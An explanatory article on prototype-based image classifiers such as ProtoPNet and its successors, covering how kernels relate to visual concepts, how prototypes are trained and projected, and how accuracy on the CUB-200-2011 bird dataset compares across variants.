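# Prototype-based image classifiers and the assumption that each network kernel stands for one concept

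## Kernels, concepts and the ways they can correspond

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. For a photograph of a small brown bird, it may return the species "clay-colored sparrow" and show that one patch resembles the head of a sparrow from the training set and another resembles a sparrow's wing bars. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the design as ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2018).

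A network computes only with numbers, so explaining its classifications in terms of heads and wings requires knowing which piece of the network stands for which visible thing. The usual candidates are the network's kernels, which are small sets of learned weights. The simplest assumption is that each kernel stands for exactly one concept, such as "beak", and each concept has exactly one kernel. Researchers disagree about how far this assumption holds and what to do where it fails.

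### How a convolutional classifier works

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A kernel (often called a "filter") is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

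A two-by-two kernel with −1 in both cells of its left column and 1 in both cells of its right column detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Over a patch with such an edge (0 on the left, 1 on the right), the weighted sum is 2. Over an evenly bright patch it is 0, and over a patch with the bright side on the left it is −2. The usual next step is a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the −2 also becomes 0. Training sets such weights by adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's mistakes.

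Each kernel produces a grid of sums called its channel, or feature map. A 3×3 kernel fits into a 4×4 image in four places, so its channel is 2×2. In general, the side length of the channel is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where i is the side length of the input, k the side length of the kernel, s the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and p the width of a border of zeros around the input. Networks also shrink channels by pooling, which replaces each small window with its largest or average value.

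Each kernel in a layer produces one channel. A kernel in the next layer has a separate slice of weights for each of those channels, and the network adds the slices' results at each position. If a layer has 512 channels, a 3×3 kernel in the next layer has 4,608 weights. Later kernels can respond to something as complex as a wing because they combine edges and textures from earlier layers. But a kernel need not respond to only one thing, since training can produce any weighted mixture of the 512 channels.

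In the bird network of Chen and colleagues, a 224×224-pixel image becomes a 7×7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 channels. The values of all the channels at one of the 49 positions form a latent patch, which represents one place in the image.

The receptive field of a latent patch is the region of the image that can influence it. Two 3×3 layers with a stride of one give a field five pixels wide, and larger strides make it grow much faster. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the general width: for every layer, take the kernel's side minus one, multiply it by the strides of all earlier layers, add these products up, and add one. The widths are 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, two standard networks on which Chen and colleagues built theirs. A latent patch in the middle of the VGG-16 grid can therefore depend on nearly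 the whole image, and any latent patch of ResNet-152 can depend on all of it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A latent patch therefore mostly describes the piece of image beneath it, but the rest of the bird can also affect it.

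The last step uses the channels to classify the image. In the simple arrangement that *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses, the network averages each channel over all positions, which gives one number per kernel. For each class, a final linear layer multiplies these averages by that class's learned weights and adds the results into a score. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. A kernel's contribution to a class score is its average times its weight for that class, so one can list how much every kernel added to the score for "sparrow", but the list doesn't identify what each kernel responds to.

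### Concepts, and two kinds of explanation

Here, a concept is a visual property or part that people could recognise across images, such as a beak, a wing or redness. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) review several definitions in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, including one under which a feature is a concept only if it matters to the model's decision. They adopt a more common and looser definition, under which a concept is anything that natural language can describe, including combinations such as "fluffy ear".

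A more formal definition of a concept helps in comparing concepts with kernels. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number from 0 (the concept is absent) to 1 (it is present). A kernel then corresponds to the concept "beak" if its channel, perhaps after rescaling, yields roughly the same numbers as the "beak" function. If no single channel does, a combination of channels still might.

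Concept-based explanations are either built-in or post-hoc. A built-in explanation, also called "ante-hoc" or "explainable by design", is part of the computation that produces the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is fitted to a network after training. Chen and colleagues argue that post-hoc visualizations of what activates a network do not explain how it reaches its decisions, whereas their own network uses its similarity scores to calculate the class.

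That argument guarantees only that a score was used in the decision, not that the score measures what a person would call a beak. A built-in explanation needs evidence of this match just as much as a post-hoc one does.

### Four ways to match kernels with concepts

Suppose the last layer of a toy network has three kernels, K1, K2 and K3, and only the concepts "wing", "beak" and "red" matter. The table gives invented activations of K1, K2 and K3, in that order, for latent patches that each contain a single concept.

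| The patch contains | One-to-one | One kernel, many concepts | Many kernels, one concept | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 |
| beak | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.7, 0.7 |
| red | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.8 |

In the one-to-one column a person can label the kernels once and read every later image from the labels.

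When one kernel serves many concepts, K1 responds to both wings and beaks. A blurred wing that activates K1 at 0.8 instead of 0.9 produces the same three numbers as a beak, and no later calculation on that patch alone can tell them apart. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, apparently not because of any feature that cats and cars share.

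Because that definition requires the concepts to be "unrelated", whether a kernel is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. One person could call K1 a detector of bird parts and count one concept, while another counts two. The clear cases are those, like the cats and cars, where no ordinary word covers everything that activates the kernel.

When many kernels represent one concept, a wing activates both K1 and K2. Switching off K1 to test whether the network depends on wings may have little effect, because K2 still carries the information. The toy network also has no kernel left for "red", because two respond to "wing" and one to "beak".

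In the many-to-many column, every kernel responds to two concepts and every concept activates two kernels. Each concept can still be read from a weighted combination of kernels, though not from any single kernel. The combination 0.8 × K1 + 0.6 × K2 − 0.6 × K3 equals 1 for the wing patch and 0 for the other two, and similar combinations pick out "beak" and "red". Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues describe both ways of representing a concept, as a single unit or as a list of weights over many units. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, divide the literature similarly, into methods that explain single neurons or kernels and methods that explain entire layers.

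### The one-to-one assumption

Under the one-to-one assumption, each kernel in a given layer stands for exactly one concept from a given list, and each concept has exactly one kernel. A kernel stands for a concept if it is active when the concept is in the image and inactive when it is not, given some threshold for what counts as active. The assumption fails when a kernel is polysemantic, meaning that it stands for more than one concept, or when a concept is spread over several kernels.

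Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) state that *ERIC*, their method for turning a trained network into logical rules, assumes that each kernel stands for one concept. They attribute the same assumption to the prototype network of Chen and colleagues, and add that the true relation may be many-to-many. However, Chen and colleagues present the prototypes as bird parts, and each prototype is a vector with one value for every channel. In their network, the assumption therefore applies to whole vectors, and individual channels may respond to any mix of concepts.

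An example from Townsend and colleagues shows the appeal of having each kernel stand for one concept. If one kernel stands for "wing" and another for "beak", the explanation of a decision can read "wing and beak, therefore bird". The arithmetic of the final layer supports this reading. If the averages of K1 (wing) and K2 (beak) are 0.9 and 0.8 and their weights for "bird" are 2 and 3, the score is 4.2, with 1.8 from the wing and 2.4 from the beak. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Geoffrey Hinton said more generally that dedicating one neuron to each thing is easy to understand and easy to connect with other representations. He also said that it becomes very inefficient when things have components, since a big yellow Volkswagen, for example, would need its own neuron.

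Wrongly assuming that each kernel stands for one concept can produce a plausible but false explanation. In the many-to-many column, for example, somebody might label K1 "wing" and K2 "beak", with a threshold of 0.5. A patch that shows only a wing gives activations of 0.8 for K1 and 0.6 for K2. Both kernels count as active, so the explanation reads "wing and beak, therefore bird", although there is no beak in the picture. The classification may still be right, so accuracy alone would not expose the error.

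### The birds

To catch such errors, researchers need images in which people have marked the parts. Most experiments on prototype networks use CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe how they built it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They gathered the photographs from Flickr and had online workers filter them. For each of 15 parts, five workers per image marked the position, and the median of their marks became the official location. Workers also answered questions about 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Each image also has a bounding box around the bird.

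A last layer with 128 channels has too few kernels for a strict one-to-one match with the 312 attributes, though a classifier may work without most of them.

The task is hard because many species, especially sparrows, look nearly alike. With the methods of the time, Wah and colleagues reached an accuracy of 10.3% on uncropped images, and 17.3% when they supplied the true part locations. Random guessing would give 0.5%. Most species have about 60 photographs, and TensorFlow's version splits the images into 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing.

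Two details affect how far one can trust accuracy figures on this dataset. Chen and colleagues cropped the images to the bounding boxes, which removes much of the background and makes their results hard to compare with those on full photographs. Caltech also warns on the download page that some of the images appear in ImageNet, the large general collection on which many networks are first trained. Chen and colleagues started with kernels trained on ImageNet, so their network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

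### Three views of a kernel

One approach is to train the network as usual and then read each kernel as one concept. ERIC does this by treating every kernel as a symbol that is true or false and looking for rules that connect the symbols.

Another view is that a kernel in a high layer usually mixes several patterns. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, give the example of a kernel that responds to both the head and the tail of an animal. Those who hold this view want to disentangle the patterns by giving each its own unit. One method does this outside the network, in a layered diagram of part patterns called an explanatory graph. Another alters the trained network. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) inserts an extra layer that gives two concepts that shared a channel their own separate channels, without changing the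 network's output.

Proponents of the remaining view address the problem during training. They add a term to the training objective that penalises a kernel for responding to more than one part or class, so that people can label the finished network's kernels one by one.

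## How a prototype network ties parts to classes

ProtoPNet ties each prototype to one species instead of relying on people to label its kernels. Its designers decide before training how many prototypes each species gets. Training then has to find prototypes that tell the species apart.

### The case for comparing parts

Chen and colleagues take their idea of a good explanation from experts. An ornithologist who identifies a sparrow can point to its head and name the species whose heads look like that. A radiologist compares a suspected tumour in an X-ray with typical images of tumours. Chen and colleagues wanted a network that explains its predictions in this form, "this looks like that", and bases them on the comparison itself.

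Comparing parts can find close matches even when no whole image is a good match. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate this with recipes. A recipe for cheesecake with strawberry topping may share its sauce with strawberry pancakes and everything else with a plain cheesecake. In the same way, a bird's belly may fit two species of sparrow while its head fits only one.

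Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) criticise post-hoc explanation in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. They point out that one can often construct several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same classification, and that all of them may be wrong. They also criticise activation maximization, which searches for the input that most activates a chosen unit. The raw results tend to be grey and hard to interpret, so researchers add a term that favours natural-looking images. The picture then reflects the added term as well as the network.

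Rudin and colleagues give an example from criminal justice. They say journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting reoffending, found that race was important in the approximation, and wrongly inferred that it was important in COMPAS too.

Heat maps show where a network found its evidence but not what that evidence resembled. Chen and colleagues add that the coarser maps usually highlight the entire object. ProtoPNet highlights a region because it is similar to a particular training patch, which the network can display. One could also find the patches that most strongly activate each kernel in an ordinary network and call them prototypes, but an explanation built on them might not match the network's decision because they play no part in calculating it.

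These arguments are weaker against some heat maps than others. A class activation map, introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, multiplies each channel by its weight for a class and adds the results at every position. The map's average equals the class score, apart from any constant that the final layer adds, so the map describes the last step of the calculation as accurately as ProtoPNet's similarity scores do. ProtoPNet's advantage over it is the comparison with a known case.

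### The earlier network with a decoder

Li and colleagues had already built a neural network whose prototypes stood for whole images. Three members of that group, Oscar Li, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin, later worked on ProtoPNet.

One prototype network uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the image from that code. For 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the encoder turns 784 pixel values into 40 numbers. The network also learns 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers. It computes the squared distance from the image's code to each prototype, uses learned weights to combine the 15 distances into a score for each of the ten digits, and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Running a prototype through the decoder shows what it looks like.

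Two extra terms in the training objective keep the prototypes meaningful. The first is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, which keeps prototypes close to real examples. The second is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data. When Li and colleagues left out the first term in an experiment with rendered cars seen from eleven angles, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

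The network classified digits with 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for a plain convolutional network of similar design. For a test image of a 6, the three closest prototypes were the three that look like a 6, and the network assigned a probability of 99.99% to the class 6.

Training sets the weight between each prototype and each digit, with no prototype assigned to a class in advance. A large negative weight means that distance from the prototype counts against the digit. One prototype decodes to a picture of a 2, but its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) are more negative than its weight for 2 (−2.69), so labelling it "2" from its picture would miss its two strongest effects. Li and colleagues describe it as shared by the three digits and note that it would look like a 7 if one hid its tail.

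The earlier network's decoder worked for digits, but Chen and colleagues report that it fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural images such as the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) adds that the approach performs less well because each prototype has to represent an entire image. ProtoPNet has no decoder. It makes each prototype identical to a latent patch of a training photograph and shows the corresponding piece of the photograph. Chen and colleagues say that removing the decoder also makes training easier.

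### From photograph to score

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network. In the VGG-16 version, this consists of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and two added layers of 1×1 kernels, which mix the channels at each position but not across positions. The output for one photograph is a 7×7 grid with D channels, or 49 latent patches of D numbers each.

A prototype is also a list of D numbers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the comparison as a kernel sliding over the grid, so a prototype is itself a kernel of an unusual sort. An ordinary kernel multiplies and adds. A prototype p measures its squared distance from the latent patch z beneath it:

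d² = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + … + (z_D − p_D)²

The squared distance ‖z − p‖² expands to ‖z‖² − 2(z · p) + ‖p‖², where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared entries of z, and z · p is the sum of the products of matching entries of z and p. Standard convolution software can therefore do most of the computation.

The network then converts distance into similarity:

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The table gives the similarity for a toy prototype with two channels, (0.9, 0.1), at two values of ε.

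| Latent patch | d² | s if ε = 0.0001 | s if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| (0.1, 0.7) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

ε sets the highest possible score, −log ε, and hardly affects the scores of patches further away. The scale is very uneven. With ε at 0.0001, a patch's score rises as much when its squared distance falls from 0.01 to zero as when it falls from infinity to 0.01. A score of 9 therefore doesn't mean "twice as similar" as 4.5 in any everyday sense.

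Squared distance penalizes a channel value equally for being above or below the prototype's by the same amount. The toy prototype has a low value in its second channel, so a patch with a high value there is a poor match even if its first channel matches perfectly. A prototype thus specifies what a patch should lack as well as what it should contain.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities, a step called max pooling. A matching bird's head therefore gets the same score anywhere in the picture, and a second match adds nothing. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original bird network had ten prototypes for each of the 200 species. Those 2,000 prototypes produce 98,000 similarities per photograph, which max pooling reduces to 2,000 scores.

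A final linear layer and softmax turn these into probabilities for the 200 species, as in the simpler classifier described earlier. The layer has one weight for each prototype-species pair, 400,000 in all.

### Training each part to belong to a species

Chen and colleagues assign every prototype to a species before training begins, so that each species has at least one. In the last layer, the weight connecting a prototype to its own species starts at +1, and the weights connecting it to other species start at −0.5. These weights stay fixed while the network learns its kernels and prototypes.

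In an early version of the paper, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 1.993 to the prototypical head of its own species and 0.697 to that of a field sparrow. If these were the only prototypes, the weights would give the clay-colored sparrow class a score of 1.993 − 0.5 × 0.697 = 1.64 and the field sparrow class a score of 0.697 − 0.5 × 1.993 = −0.30.

With the starting weights, each species' score equals 1.5 times the sum of its own similarities, minus half the sum of all similarities in the network. The second part is the same for every species, and softmax depends only on differences between scores, so weights of 1.5 and 0 would produce exactly the same probabilities. In the example, the lead of 1.94 is 1.5 times the difference between 1.993 and 0.697. Chen and colleagues credit the negative weights with encouraging prototypes that are characteristic of one species,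 but competition between classes in softmax discourages resemblance to the wrong species' prototypes with or without them.

The training objective has three parts:

CrossEntropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms. For an image x of species y, Chen and colleagues define these as follows:

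Clst = average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖², for any patch z of x and any prototype p of species y

Sep = −(average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖², for any patch z of x and any prototype p of another species)

Lowering the cluster cost, Clst, gives every photograph at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. Lowering the separation cost, Sep, moves the patches of a photograph away from the 1,990 prototypes of other species. The separation cost was new. The cluster cost resembles the term Li and colleagues used to spread their prototypes over the data, but it compares patches, and only with prototypes of the same class.

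Both costs use only the closest pair of patch and prototype in each photograph. A picture of a warbler satisfies the cluster cost if one of its 49 patches matches one of the warbler's ten prototypes, so the other nine can duplicate that one or match something else. The only labels are species names, so no part of the objective refers to heads or wings. Prototypes that look like bird parts emerge because those parts are useful for telling species apart.

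The separation cost also affects what kind of concept a prototype can represent. If one of the clay-colored sparrow's prototypes matched any plain brown belly, photographs of other sparrows would come close to it and the cost would rise. Training therefore favours a prototype for the clay-colored sparrow's head over one for heads in general. The attributes in CUB-200-2011, such as belly colour, apply across many species. ProtoPNet has no unit for such a shared attribute and has to learn it again for each species.

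After this stage, a prototype is close to some real latent patches but usually identical to none. Prototype projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from any training image of its own species:

p ← the patch z that minimises ‖z − p‖², among all latent patches of that species' training images

A species has about 30 training photographs, which gives roughly 1,470 candidate patches without counting altered copies. If the search weren't restricted to the same species, the nearest patch might come from a lookalike, and the network would then display a field sparrow as evidence for a clay-colored sparrow. Projection takes about as much computation as running the photographs through an ordinary convolutional layer.

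The final stage of training refits only the last layer. It minimises cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of all weights between prototypes and species other than their own. This problem is convex, so gradual improvement cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The penalty drives most of these weights from −0.5 to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning of the form "this bird is species B because it doesn't look like species A", which people find less helpful than a positive match. They report that this step also improves accuracy.

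Donnelly and colleagues go further in a later variant by setting every weight between a prototype and other species to exactly zero, so a prototype can count only for its own species.

Their work is also a reason to be careful about reading the remaining weights as the importance of each part. They kept the kernels and prototypes fixed and searched for the many last layers that perform almost equally well. In one case, they required a model that did not use prototype 414, and the replacement performed similarly but gave roughly twice the weight to prototype 415, which showed something fairly different. The weights in any one trained network are therefore one of several sets that fit the data about equally well.

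### How far projection can change a prediction

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can alter the scores. Chen and colleagues prove that for some images it cannot alter the predicted class. Their theorem concerns an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. It assumes that each species has the same number m′ of prototypes, and that each prototype's nearest patch in the image stays the same. It also limits how far the prototypes may move, using a number δ between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

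Δ = m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the correct class leads the runner-up by at least 2Δ, projection leaves the prediction unchanged.

The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is close to 2 when δ is near 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 2.25 when δ is 0.5. With ten prototypes per species, Δ therefore lies between about 6.9 and 8.1, and the correct species needs a lead of at least 13.9 points.

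Softmax turns a lead of 13.9 into a ratio of about a million, so the guarantee covers only images for which the network assigns the correct species at least about a million times the probability of any other. The theorem assumes last-layer weights of 1 and 0, but the weights are 1 and −0.5 when projection takes place. These weights multiply every lead by 1.5, as the sparrow example showed, so the lead must be at least 20.8, or odds of about a billion to one.

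The limits on movement are also strict. Each prototype of the correct species must lie within a squared distance of 1 − δ from some patch of the image, and it may move by no more than √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from that patch, so a prototype that fits the image better may move less. For example, if δ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.1 (a squared distance of 0.01), the prototype may move by about 0.022. The cluster cost helps meet these limits by pulling patches and prototypes together before projection.

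These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails them may well keep its class. The theorem explains why projection does little harm when prototypes barely move. Comparing a trained network's accuracy before and after projection is a more informative test.

### From a latent patch to a picture of a woodpecker

A prototype is still a list of numbers after projection, so a visualization step is needed to find the matching piece of the photograph. This step runs the source photograph through the finished network, computes the 7×7 map of similarities to the prototype, and enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. The prototype's picture is the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel whose similarity is at or above the 95th percentile.

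The top 5% of pixels in a 224×224 photograph is about 2,500 pixels, and one grid cell covers 1,024, so the rectangle is larger than a single cell however narrowly the prototype responds. If two separate regions have high values, the rectangle also includes the area between them. The method locates the patch by its position in the grid and ignores its receptive field, so pixels outside the rectangle may also have influenced the patch.

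Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The network compares the photograph's 49 latent patches with each of the woodpecker's prototypes. One prototype, which shows the head of a training bird, responds most strongly to the head in the new photograph, with a similarity of 6.499. Another shows a wing and responds most strongly to the wing, with a similarity of 4.392. The network marks the matching regions with boxes, multiplies each similarity by its last-layer weight and adds the results to get a score for the species. It scores all other species the same way, and the red-bellied woodpecker scores highest.

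If both weights were exactly 1, the head and wing would together contribute 10.9 points. If ε is 0.0001, their scores correspond to squared distances from their prototypes of about 0.0014 for the head and 0.012 for the wing. The wing's squared distance is almost nine times the head's, although its score is about two thirds as high. The value of ε can be at most about 0.0015, because a larger one would put the highest possible similarity below the head's score of 6.499.

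A user can check each step of this explanation. The boxes show which regions the network compared, and the weighted scores add up to the prediction. But the user has to judge by eye whether the network matched the two heads because they are heads or because of some other property the patches share.

Chen and colleagues examined this question in two ways. They found the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay. All three were wings of that species and responded to the wing in the photograph. For a cardinal, all three were heads and responded to the head. They also looked for the image patches nearest to particular prototypes. One prototype's nearest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, another's were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and a third's were all gull feet.

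"This Looks Like That" reports that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning and mostly come from the prototype's own species. The match in species is unsurprising, because the cluster and separation costs encourage it. The match in body part is better evidence of a shared meaning, since no term in the objective requires it. However, the examples were selected, and people judged by eye what the patches had in common.

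Some prototypes also match patches from several species. According to Chen and colleagues, these prototypes usually represent background, such as foliage or sky, and the network can remove them automatically. A patch assigned to a species therefore doesn't necessarily show part of the bird.

### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the plain network. They trained both on the same cropped photographs. Each species had few photographs, so they added rotated, skewed, sheared, distorted and mirrored copies until each had about 1,200. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs, in percent.

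| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Prototypes improved the accuracy of the two VGG networks, which were the weakest, and lowered the accuracy of the ResNets by more than three points. The best plain network was 2.1 points ahead of the best single ProtoPNet. Rudin and colleagues cite ProtoPNet among methods that gain interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, and they argue that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between the two. But the ResNets' loss here is clear, though modest, since results varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs.

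Adding up the class scores of several ProtoPNets recovers the lost accuracy. A combination based on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 reached 84.8% on cropped bird photographs, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a less interpretable network. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% separately and 80.8% together, while MA-CNN, the best rival in the comparison, reached 86.5%. Combined ProtoPNets reached 91.4% on a dataset of 196 car models, against 92.8% for MA-CNN.

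Chen and colleagues argue that the combination is as interpretable as a single network because its score is still a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes. But with three networks and ten prototypes per species in each, the explanation grows to 30 comparisons for each candidate species, and the similarity scores come from three different latent spaces. Combining plain networks usually raises their accuracy too, so the combination's accuracy of 84.8% does not show that a network can use prototypes without losing accuracy.

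*This Looks Better than That* (2024) reports that the original ProtoPNet achieved the highest accuracy among part-prototype networks on the bird dataset with only better tuning and a similarity based on angles instead of distances. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues found that the change to angles also makes the network much less sensitive to its training settings.

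## Shared, structured and distinct prototypes

ProtoPNet gives each species ten prototypes that no other species can share, and several of the ten may show the same part. Later networks let species share prototypes, change how prototypes produce a decision, or force the prototypes of one species to differ from each other.

### Sharing prototypes between species

In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) object to exclusive prototypes for two reasons. Explanations with thousands of prototypes are hard to follow, and the separation cost pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when they show the same thing, which can make predictions unstable. For example, ProtoPNet may learn one vector for the Henslow sparrow's eye and a distant vector for the same eye on the Lincoln sparrow.

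ProtoPShare trains an ordinary ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and then merges those that behave alike. Because training has pushed matching prototypes apart, the distance between two vectors is a poor guide to whether they match. ProtoPShare instead compares the scores that two prototypes p and q give to the same training photographs:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / (sum over photographs of (score of p − score of q)²)

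Suppose prototype p scores 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on three photographs and prototype q scores 3.8, 1.1 and 0.5. The squared differences add up to 0.05, so the similarity, which is the inverse of that sum, is 20. A prototype with scores of 1.0, 4.0 and 0.5 would have a similarity to p of only 0.06. When two prototypes merge, one is deleted and the species that used it uses the other instead. The last layer is briefly retrained after each round of merging.

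With ResNet-34 and 400 prototypes left after merging, ProtoPShare classified 74.7% of the test birds correctly, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start. In one case, eighteen prototypes from seventeen species merged into one, and all of them showed a belly brighter than the wings. But Rymarczyk and colleagues also merged random pairs, and this worked surprisingly well even after merging had removed half the prototypes. Accuracy after merging is weak evidence that the merged prototypes shared a meaning, because retraining can make up for many bad merges.

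During training, ProtoPool learns which species share a prototype, so it needs no merging afterwards. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) give the bird network a pool of 202 prototypes and each species ten slots. A slot holds a probability for every prototype in the pool, and its score is the average of the prototypes' scores weighted by these probabilities. At first, each prototype has a probability of about 0.005 in every slot. By the end of training, one prototype in each slot has a probability close to 1.

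Gumbel-Softmax produces this change. It adds random noise to the slot's values, divides them by a "temperature" and applies softmax. Without noise, values of 1.0 and 0.5 for two prototypes give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. Gradually lowering the temperature turns a soft mixture into a choice, which training can still adjust as the temperature falls. Another penalty adds up the cosines between the slots of each species, which discourages a species from filling two slots with the same prototype.

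With 2,000 slots and 202 prototypes, each prototype fills about ten slots on average. In one example, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each has three of its own for its head and wings. A prototype can therefore stand for an attribute that many species have.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score, because ProtoPNet's score can be high for a prototype that matches the whole background. The new score, called focal similarity, is the highest similarity in the image minus the average over all positions. A striped-wing prototype with a maximum similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 scores 5.58. A sky prototype with a similarity of 5 at 40 of the 49 positions and 0 elsewhere would score only 0.9.

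With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes. Sharing prototypes therefore cut their number by almost 90% without lowering accuracy.

### Prototypes as tests in a decision tree

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a series of questions. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, place one prototype at each branching point of a binary tree. The network finds the latent patch z nearest to the prototype p and sends the image to the right with a weight of

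exp(−‖z − p‖)

and to the left with the remainder. At a distance of 0.1 the right branch gets 0.90, and at a distance of 2 it gets 0.14. Each end point of the tree, or leaf, holds learned probabilities for the 200 species. The prediction averages these over all leaves, and the weight of a leaf is the product of the branch weights on the way to it.

One path to the scarlet tanager requires a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. If the chest and wing each get a weight of 0.9 and the stripe gets 0.2, the leaf's weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.65. After training, the network can follow only the heavier branch at each split without losing accuracy, so a person can read the path as a list of yes-or-no answers.

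A tree of height h starts with 2ʰ leaves and 2ʰ − 1 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues then remove leaves whose probabilities are nearly uniform, along with prototypes that no longer lead to useful leaves. The bird tree keeps about 200 prototypes and uses eight on average to classify a photograph. Eight is close to the minimum, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 128 outcomes, fewer than the number of bird species.

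The tree treats the absence of a part as evidence, which Chen and colleagues had tried to avoid in ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues argue that using absence this way requires fewer prototypes and better resembles human reasoning. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree might call a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, even though many other species lack them too. The objection is strongest for leaves reached through a run of "no" answers. It is weaker for the tanager, because the missing stripe only narrows down birds that have already matched on chest and wing.

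ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on birds with a ResNet-50 backbone (the network that supplies the latent patches) first trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. ProtoPool reached 85.5% with the same backbone and number of prototypes. ProtoTree is also less dependable on other data. In a comparison in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), it correctly classified only 17.5% of photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, against 92.1% for ProtoPNet.

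### Channels as prototypes

In the networks above, a prototype is a vector with one value for every channel. PIP-Net, which Nauta and others introduced in 2023, instead treats each channel of the last feature map as a prototype's similarity map, as Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller explain in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025). The number of channels therefore limits the number of prototypes, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) points out. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, the limit is 768.

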